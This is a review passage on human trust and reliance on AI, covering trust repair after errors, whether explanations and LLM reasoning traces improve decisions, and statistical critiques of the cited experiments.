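After a system fails, its developers can improve it, send users a message about the failure, or do both. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, separated the effects of the improvement and the message. They showed 300 people a simulated AI that identified images with high accuracy, then low, then high again. Half of the participants saw shapes and half saw animals. Some images were familiar, such as rectangles or dogs, and others were shapes the researchers had invented or animals few people know.

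Participants received no feedback, but anyone could see that the AI was wrong when it called a rectangle a circle. After mistakes like this, they became less willing to accept its answers about images they didn't recognise. Judging the AI by its visible mistakes works only if its accuracy on familiar cases is a good guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. If a program were excellent at diagnosing common illnesses but poor at rare ones, a doctor who judged it by the common ones would trust it too much on the rare ones.

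Just before the AI improved, each participant received an apology from it, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better, an announcement that its model had been updated, or no message. Improvement without a message restored only part of the lost trust. The update announcement worked best, followed by the apology and then the promise. Denial worked worst, leaving people with less trust than no message did.

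After the update message, people trusted the AI more than they had before it made any mistakes. The message fairly described what they then saw, since the AI did improve. But its accuracy improved equally in every group, so the extra trust came from the announcement and not from the AI's performance. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, that part of the trust was unwarranted. A company could announce an update that changed nothing, and this experiment can't show how long users would take to notice.

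### Trust over weeks and years

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single sessions. The betting game took an average of 6.7 minutes, Freel and colleagues' experiment about 14, and Nourani and colleagues' about 20. Ahn and colleagues advertised theirs as taking less than 20 minutes. The effects these papers describe as lasting therefore lasted for dozens of answers. Someone who had a night to think about a bad experience, or heard a colleague defend the system, might react differently.

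Studies that follow people for longer are still rare, even among those from 2025 and 2026. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a doctoral dissertation from December 2025, includes an experiment in which people planned deliveries with an AI's help in four sessions over two weeks, while the AI's performance changed. Across its studies, the dissertation found that some early experiences led people to rely on the AI too much or too little for a time. People also grew more tolerant of an AI's errors as they became more familiar with it. The dissertation cautions that this tolerance is not always appropriate, because users who no longer mind errors may also have stopped checking for them.

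*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. They could describe its faults clearly but had come to trust it anyway. Inconsistency disrupted their trust. One source of it was the developers' frequent attempts to improve the system, which made it harder to understand and control. In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, news of an update was the best way to restore trust. Participants in that experiment heard about one update and saw the AI improve straight away, whereas the logistics experts had to keep relearning a tool they used in their daily work.

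The same experts sometimes overrode decisions they knew were correct in order to protect their colleagues' well-being. This would look like underreliance in a log of their decisions, and a researcher without the interviews might have attributed it to distrust.

A survey panel could show how trust changes from month to month, which interviews can't. *From Creepiness to Delegation* (Ehrhardt) describes a panel that questioned Americans six times between late 2024 and mid-2025 about their favorite chatbot. It is designed to test whether a fall in a person's trust has a larger effect than an equal rise, and whether changes in trust predict what people later hand over to AI. The conference abstract reports no results. Of the 1,007 people who answered the first survey, 434 answered the last. If people who had lost interest in AI were more likely to drop out, the panel will make trust look more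 durable than it is.

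## Why explanations raise acceptance more than accuracy

Explanations often make people accept more of an AI's answers, both right and wrong, so they add little to the accuracy of people's decisions. Researchers have suggested that people take an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, that they overestimate how well they understand the system, or that checking an explanation seems to take more effort than it is worth. Each account fits some experiments better than others.

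### When the AI is no better than its users

Several early experiments seemed to show that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people accept more answers would have raised their scores. Their examples include:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with explained advice |
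|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, one experiment | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, another experiment | 55% | 86% | 74% |
| Predicting income | 65% | 75% | 73% |

Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the US law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the law-school questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its stated confidence. Some also saw reasons for the answer, given as highlighted words in the reviews or short written arguments for the law-school questions. Participants found out after each question whether they were right, and those judging reviews could earn an extra bonus only by being more accurate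 than the AI.

People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not measurably improve their accuracy. On the beer reviews, people were 82 per cent accurate alone, 89 per cent accurate with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent accurate when the AI also explained its answer. On the beer reviews and law-school questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can easily cancel out. If an AI is right 84 per cent of the time, a gain of one percentage point when it is right offsets a loss of about five points when it is wrong.

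Explanations did improve accuracy on the book reviews, by 5 per cent, when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing these mistakes taught people to rely on the AI less. Explanations written by a person instead of the AI did not significantly improve accuracy on either kind of review, although more participants found them useful.

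Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on facts such as age, education and occupation. Participants made a prediction, saw the AI's, and chose between them. Participants alone were correct about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the AI. When the AI's confidence was above 80 per cent, participants who were shown it switched to the AI's prediction more often than those who were not. Showing confidence therefore improved the calibration of their trust, but it did not make their decisions more accurate, probably because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people.

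In a second experiment, a bar chart showed how much each fact had counted for or against the AI's prediction. Zhang and colleagues hoped that people would see a chart with no strong bars and realize the prediction was doubtful. But people who saw the charts switched no more often than people who saw the prediction alone, and they switched about equally often whether the AI's confidence was high or low. Only nine people saw the charts, and with groups that small, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. It is therefore weak evidence that explanations fail to calibrate trust, and no evidence that they increase acceptance. Bansal and colleagues provide much better evidence on both points.

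### Explanations as a sign of competence

People may respond more to the presence of an explanation than to its content. In a classic experiment published in 1978, Ellen Langer and two fellow psychologists had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier, giving a real reason, no reason, or the empty reason that they had to make copies. According to the summary in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), having a reason affected how people responded, but its content made little difference. Langer and her colleagues attributed this to "mindlessness", in which people automatically comply once they hear a reason.

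*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an important limit. People accepted less informative reasons when the inconvenience was small, and the psychologists proposed that people consider a reason carefully only if something prompts them to. A doctor about to prescribe a dangerous drug has more reason to read an explanation closely than someone choosing lunch.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether explanations must convey information to raise trust. Each of 30 people used software that recommended food, with either no explanations, real ones, or "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but convey no information. People reported similar trust with placebic and real explanations. But with only about ten people in each group, even a large difference could have gone undetected. The result also covers only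 the trust people reported, not how much they relied on the recommendations.

*Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) used a larger sample, 162 people, and a system that made unreliable predictions on a task they could hardly judge for themselves. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations reported significantly more trust than those who saw only the predictions. This fits the idea that users who can't assess an answer treat the explanation as evidence that the system is competent.

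But an explanation can make people less likely to accept an answer. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. The AI gave some of them "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but did not describe how it had reached its predictions. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave these explanations than when it gave none. The explanations may have given participants something to disagree with, since they tended to stick to their own intuitions and most people have opinions about pop songs.

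People who can give reasons for an answer often know more than people who can't, so treating an explanation as a sign of competence is sensible. This works badly with software that explains every answer, because the explanation is there whether the answer is right or wrong. If explanations make every answer more convincing by the same amount, they change a user's response bias but not d′, so the user accepts more answers without getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

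### The illusion of understanding

People tend to think they understand how things work better than they do, until someone asks them to explain. Psychologists first described this "illusion of explanatory depth" with everyday objects such as zips. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for it in explainable AI. Forty people in supervised sessions and 107 crowd workers online used explanations of individual predictions to work out how an AI behaved in general. The explanations came from SHAP, a feature-attribution method that divides a prediction among the facts that contributed to it. When the researchers examined participants' understanding of the AI, participants rated their own understanding lower than they had before.

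A user with this illusion of understanding might see no need to check the AI's answers, but Chromik and colleagues studied understanding, not acceptance, so that link is a guess. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that an AI's advice made people slightly more confident in their decisions, but found no evidence that explanations increased their confidence further. This counts against the guess, because a false sense of understanding might be expected to make people more confident in their decisions.

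Understanding how a model works doesn't necessarily make people more accurate either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most with a model's help. Everyone with a model saw the same prediction for each apartment, but only some saw the formula behind it. The simplest formula was a fixed amount plus $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

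People who saw this formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they did understand it. In the first experiment, they also reported more confidence in its predictions than people who used a more complicated model with a hidden formula, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they did not follow its predictions for ordinary apartments any more closely, although they would have done better if they had, because the model was more accurate than they were. The difference in confidence did not appear again in the second experiment, which used lower prices.

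When the model made a large mistake, people who could see its formula corrected it less than people who could not, even though the formula might have helped them notice it. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. The reported statistics imply differences of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations in the three experiments where this happened. Seeing the formula increased acceptance on this unusual apartment, where people should have trusted the model least, but not in general, so they became worse at discriminating between good and bad predictions.

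Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula gave people too much to take in, so they overlooked the odd number of bathrooms. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, some participants were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and for them the formula again made no significant difference. Both results fit this account, but a warning that tells people where to look could help whatever the reason they missed the problem.

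### Whether users can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI's answer is that there is a route through a maze. Without an explanation, the user would have to solve the maze to be sure. If the AI draws the route, the user can quickly trace it, accept the answer if the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and otherwise solve the maze alone. A user who does this can outperform the AI.

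Checking a route doesn't always answer the question. If the line goes through a wall, that route fails, but another might exist. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a valid route to one of them is little help. Fok and Weld predict that an explanation showing the shortest route to each exit would be useful.

Explanations of the same type can differ in whether they let users check the AI's answer. A highlighted sentence from a reliable biography is enough to confirm that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, but highlighted praise for a film's special effects is not enough to confirm that a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. In that case, the AI's answer is wrong even though its reason is plausible. Users may also reject a correct answer if they notice that the AI gave a bad reason for it.

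On this view, a user making a single decision benefits more from an explanation that lets them check the answer than from one that is faithful to how the AI reached it. For example, a correct route through a maze is useful even if the AI found it in some other way, while a faithful list of thousands of numerical weights doesn't help a user who can't work through them. Faithful explanations may still help users learn how a system behaves over time and help developers find its faults.

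Fok and Weld compared their theory with results from 29 tasks in earlier studies. In 21 of these, the explanations did not let users verify the answer, and people with AI did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In five, users could verify the answer, and people with AI did outperform both. In the other three, people with AI outperformed both even though users could not verify the answer. They also did so without explanations, so these results do not contradict the theory.

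The close match may partly reflect how the explanations were classified. Fok and Weld decided which ones allowed verification when the results were already known, and they don't describe any independent check of their decisions. At least one of the five successes is also doubtful. It is a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber in which people used an AI that showed the evidence behind its answers. Bansal and colleagues, whose team included both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it as a case where people with AI did not outperform the AI alone. They also noted that the original paper did not report exactly how accurate the AI was on the questions used.

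Even perfect verification doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, as Fok and Weld show with another example. Two people label images with an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. They accept all its right answers and label the other images themselves. The accuracy of their final answers is:

final accuracy = AI's accuracy + (1 − AI's accuracy) × person's accuracy

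If an AI is right 10 per cent of the time and two people accept all its right answers and reject all its wrong ones, both are relying on it appropriately. But someone who is right 80 per cent of the time alone will reach 82 per cent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), while someone who is right 50 per cent of the time alone will reach 55 per cent. The difference comes entirely from how often they find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. An explanation that exposes an error is therefore of limited value to someone who can't find a better answer.

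### The effort of checking

Users who can check an answer may decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as the result of users weighing effort against benefits. Accepting the AI's answer takes almost no effort, while checking it or doing the task alone takes some. They predict that an explanation will reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier. The explanations in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on the fat content of meals may not have done so, since working through a list of ingredients may have taken about as much effort as judging the photograph.

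Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

The highlighted route did not clearly reduce overreliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). In large mazes (50 by 50), which take much longer to solve, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. The researchers then gave the route as written directions, such as "left, left, up", which people had to follow square by square. In medium and large mazes, overreliance was higher with the directions than with the highlighted route, and no different from overreliance without any explanation.

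In the version that was easiest to check, the route turned blue after it went through a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong answer with this version, though only 15 people saw it. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. If an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, someone who catches and corrects every error gains an average of 0.2 cents per maze at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one. In the last experiment, people valued explanations more highly when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to understand.

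Fok and Weld cite these experiments to support their argument, and both groups agree that explanations help by making answers easier to verify. Vasconcelos and colleagues show that being able to check an answer is not enough for an explanation to help. Users could check the highlighted route in a small maze, but the highlighting made no difference because the maze was easy to solve without it. The written directions described the whole route, but following them took too much effort.

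Researchers disagree about how much better explanations would help. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed in some earlier studies because they did not make checking easy enough, which designers might be able to fix. Fok and Weld think that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. For instance, no explanation lets a judge verify today whether a defendant will reoffend next year. The maze experiments don't show how many real tasks are like mazes, because every wrong answer in them came with a visible fault.

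The effort of checking also explains only part of the pattern. If people ignored explanations that took too much effort to check, they would accept as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanations. This happened with the written directions, but Bansal and colleagues found that explanations could increase acceptance of wrong answers. People may have used the explanations to save effort by skimming the text. Someone who reads only the highlighted praise in a review, for example, will miss the complaint at the end. Of 138 participants who mentioned using the explanations, 29 said they had used them to skim, and only 17 said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning.

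### What the meta-analyses show

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable AI systems were and how much users trusted them. This is weak by the scale they use in the paper, though their abstract calls it moderate, and it accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. The spread of results between studies suggests that the true correlation in a new setting could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4.

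A correlation between explainability and trust is weak evidence that explanations improve accuracy. Explanations might raise trust by making right answers more convincing or by making every answer more convincing. Both could produce the same correlation, but only the first would help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Most of the studies also measured trust with questionnaires. If explanations affected behaviour only through reported trust, and trust ratings generally correlated with behaviour at 0.43, as they did in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the correlation between explainability and following advice would be less than 0.1.

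The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is more relevant to accuracy because it combined measures of performance. Across 74 studies, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and explanations did not change this. The comparison is demanding because people could do better with explained advice than with unexplained advice and still do worse than a very accurate AI.

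Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 studies and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. With explanations but no such feedback, people working with AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, though the uncertainty ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback helps people learn when to rely on the AI, so that explanations become useful.

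The evidence for this is thin. Only 24 of the 370 results, from four studies, came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. In one of those studies, by Bansal and colleagues, people with AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone, whether or not they saw explanations. The positive result may therefore be partly due to the choice of an AI about as accurate as its users. Berger and colleagues found effects in the same direction when they adjusted for other features of the studies, but acknowledge that their results are correlational. None of the 74 studies compared the same task with and without feedback.

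Ahn and colleagues did make that comparison in their speed-dating experiments, and found that feedback did not make explanations more effective. But the bar charts they used as explanations could not show whether someone would really want a second date. Feedback might be more useful with explanations that look different when the AI is wrong, because users could then learn to recognise errors.

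## Explanations and reasoning traces written by language models

Feature attributions are calculated from a model, but a language model writes its explanations as ordinary text and can argue as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each of 12 questions was correct, then to do the same for the wrong answer. ChatGPT wrote a supporting paragraph every time. The paragraphs resembled what it wrote when asked only the question, and only three of the 12 arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves.

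Like other explanations by language models, reasoning traces are not always faithful. Palod and colleagues cite two 2025 papers as evidence, one led by Yanda Chen and the other by Iván Arcuschin. They also cite experiments in which models gave correct answers after traces that meant nothing to a reader, and they describe the link between a correct trace and a correct answer as loose. Many users never see the trace. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries instead, which might leave out the step where the model went wrong.

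Readers often assume that explanations and reasoning traces accurately describe how a model reached its answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses at least partly described how it had reached its answers, especially if the responses went step by step or cited sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this idea.

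### When the explanation supports a wrong answer

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment with the version of ChatGPT available that year. Eighty crowd workers judged whether claims that other people had written to fool readers were true or false. Some participants saw only the claims, some also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and some saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages. ChatGPT was right about 78 per cent of the claims. The table shows how often participants judged the claims correctly.

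| What participants saw | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

Participants given a wrong explanation did worse than those given no help. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so the wrong ones do not seem to have made them stop and think. The harm from wrong explanations does not show in overall accuracy, which was 74 per cent with explanations and 73 per cent with passages. Participants took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half minutes with passages.

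When ChatGPT was right, users judged correctly more often with explanations than with passages, by 8 percentage points. When it was wrong, they judged correctly less often with explanations, by 19 points. On these figures, explanations lead to more correct judgements than passages only if the AI is right more than about 70 per cent of the time (19 ÷ 27). Current models would exceed that accuracy on many tasks.

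Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer model, GPT-4o, and a larger sample. The 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta gave its answer with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
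|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by almost 5. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between those increases, so most of the effect looks like a greater general tendency to accept answers. People who saw explanations were also more confident in their final answers, whether Theta was right or wrong, and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

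### Sources and contradictions

Sources had a different effect from explanations. Without an explanation, sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. If an AI is right more than about 57 per cent of the time, people would give more correct answers with explanations and sources together than with sources alone, though they would also accept more of the AI's errors.

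Of the 308 participants, 189 did not click on any source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had sources but did not click, and about 20 per cent for people who had no sources. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Even people who clicked accepted 63 per cent of the wrong answers, although the sources were generally accurate and relevant.

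Some participants treated the presence of links as a sign of credibility, and 29 wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking sources. This rule of thumb would mislead users if an AI cited irrelevant or invented sources. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of AI responses, one of higher quality than the other. Naming sources raised trust more than anything else they tried, but only for factual or technical questions, and people largely ignored the sources on subjective ones.

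Making evidence easier to inspect may lower people's trust in a language model without changing how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that shows the claims in a model's answers about research papers beside the evidence for them. The 26 people who tried it trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, by a little under half a standard deviation, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. Some edited the model's answers very little because they were short of time, which may have hidden an effect.

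Contradictions within an explanation can also make readers less likely to accept a wrong answer. One of Theta's wrong responses included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. Participants still accepted 70 per cent of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83 per cent of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose by accident in three of the 12 questions, so other features of those questions could account for part of the gap.

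### What the model knows and what users believe

The probabilities a language model calculates often give some indication that its answer may be wrong, but its explanation does not convey this. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared users' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old. A language model calculates a probability for each possible continuation of a text, so for multiple-choice questions the researchers measured the model's confidence by the probability it gave each option. For short-answer questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "true". Participants saw only the answer and a written explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

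The researchers measured discrimination by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' own confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' confidence had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60. If the bell curves of signal detection theory describe the ratings, AUC converts to d′ as follows:

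d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

The models' d′ was therefore about 1, and the participants' was between 0.3 and 0.4. Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models did worse than they would on a typical set, which participants may not have expected.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for this task was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

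Steyvers and colleagues then reanalyzed the second experiment's data using only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for an answer the model considered unlikely. In these cases, users' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because they did not know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39 per cent of the time.

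### Traces, summaries and dual explanations

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation among people who could not easily check the answers. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person judged whether an AI's answers to eight problems were right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the answers were wrong. All the answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model whose full reasoning trace is available to users.

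There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answers. The second also saw R1's full trace, and the third a summary of the trace by another model. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation, which argued that the answer was correct. The fifth saw a dual explanation, which gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not be. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote both kinds of explanation using only the problem and R1's answer. The last column of the table gives d′, calculated from the reported rates.

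| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 |
| One-sided | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Dual | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only dual explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this for traces. People who saw full traces accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw no explanation, and accepted considerably more of the right ones. Their ability to tell the two apart, measured by d′, was about the same as with dual explanations. Palod and colleagues also report that explanations increased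 false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but that share was highest without explanations (47.3 per cent) and lowest with dual explanations (40.9 per cent).

All these differences are uncertain. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so even if every answer were independent, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about 7 percentage points:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.07

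Dual explanations lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points compared with no explanation. This difference is only about one standard error, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because each person gave multiple answers.

The paper's appendix reports a mixed model comparing dual explanations with each of the other conditions. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with one-sided explanations as with dual ones (p = 0.017), but dual explanations did not differ significantly from full traces (p = 0.139) or from no explanation (p = 0.156). People without explanations had lower odds of judging an answer correctly than people with dual explanations (p = 0.032).

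Even the two significant results look doubtful. The interval reported for the first runs from 1.11 to 2.70, which implies a standard error of 0.23 for the logarithm of the odds ratio. The raw counts give a larger one:

√(1/58 + 1/42 + 1/45 + 1/51) ≈ 0.29

With one-sided explanations, people accepted 58 wrong answers and rejected 42. With dual explanations, they accepted 45 and rejected 51. These counts give a standard error of about 0.29, and allowing for several answers from each person should make it larger, not smaller. With a standard error of 0.29, the p-value would be about 0.06, and the same check raises the other p-value from 0.032 to about 0.11. The appendix's intervals for the unadjusted differences in wrong answers accepted all include zero.

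The experiment offers weak evidence that dual explanations lead people to accept fewer wrong answers than one-sided explanations do, and no evidence that full traces lead people to accept more wrong answers. The largest difference from the group without explanations was in right answers accepted, which full traces raised by 14.6 points. This difference is a little over two standard errors, without adjusting for repeated answers, but the appendix includes no test of it.

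Si and colleagues had earlier tried something similar, showing people ChatGPT's argument that a claim was true beside its argument that the claim was false. People relied less on wrong explanations, but they judged the claims no more accurately than people who read the Wikipedia passages. An example from Palod and colleagues suggests why a case against an answer may be of limited use. R1 had solved an integral correctly, and V3's output listed possible mistakes as reasons for doubt, such as misapplying a rule about symmetry, but identified none in R1's answer. An attentive reader might find such a weak case reassuring, but a reader who couldn't follow the mathematics would see only two fluent arguments.

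After each problem, participants also reported whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83 per cent of one-sided explanations and 56.5 per cent of full traces, even though V3 had written the one-sided explanations without access to R1's reasoning. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's point that users' ratings measure plausibility and not faithfulness.

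Those ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of answers and correctly judged 56 per cent. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted 36 per cent and correctly judged 67 per cent. But they rated the trace after deciding whether to accept the answer, so they may have called it helpful because it led to an answer they had already accepted. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites another study in which highlighting parts of a trace helped people recognize right answers but could also make wrong ones persuasive.

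### Finding the flaw in the reasoning

A reader who spots a mistake in an AI's reasoning has good reason to doubt its answer. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how often people spot such mistakes. Each of 800 crowd workers saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it, and the AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers removed an important step, added a contradiction, or added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. Participants reported whether they saw an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

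Readers reported an error in 69 per cent of cases with a contradiction, 66 per cent of those with an invented detail, and 39 per cent of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5 per cent of cases where the reasoning was sound. People may overlook a missing step because nothing on the page looks wrong, or because the step seems too obvious to need stating. Six AI models given the same task also had the most trouble with missing steps. The researchers found that missing steps, the flaw readers noticed least often, were also the most common flaw in reasoning these models wrote themselves.

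People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 compared with 3.23), while those who noticed an error gave it 1.99. Trust also correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). Park and colleagues suggest that people who agree with a verdict look less closely at the reasoning. A correlation alone can't establish this, but the researchers also varied whether the verdict matched or contradicted the label in the collection of moral scenarios they used.

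| Reasoning | Reported an error, verdict matched the label | Reported an error, verdict contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

When the verdict contradicted the label, people reported more errors of every kind, but they also reported far more errors in sound reasoning. The gap between sound reasoning and reasoning with a missing step was 27 points when the verdict matched the label and 21 points when it did not. Contradictory verdicts seem to have made readers more suspicious without making them clearly better at finding flaws. Some of that suspicion was reasonable, since a reader who is sure a verdict is wrong has reason to think the reasoning contains an error too.

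The researchers also rewrote the reasoning to sound confident, with words such as "definitely" and "clear", or cautious, with words such as "might" and "possibly". People reported errors in 40.5 per cent of cases with the confident wording and 50.4 per cent with the cautious wording, while their trust in the system hardly differed. These percentages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the difference may come from fewer false alarms with the confident wording.

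The format of a trace may also affect how easily people find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats for *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026). The formats included a plain series of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a list of smaller problems to solve in order. The researchers put one error into some of the solutions and asked 50 people, recruited through university classes, to find it.

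| Format | Preferred it overall | Found the faulty step | Reported an error in sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan, then execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Smaller problems in order | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

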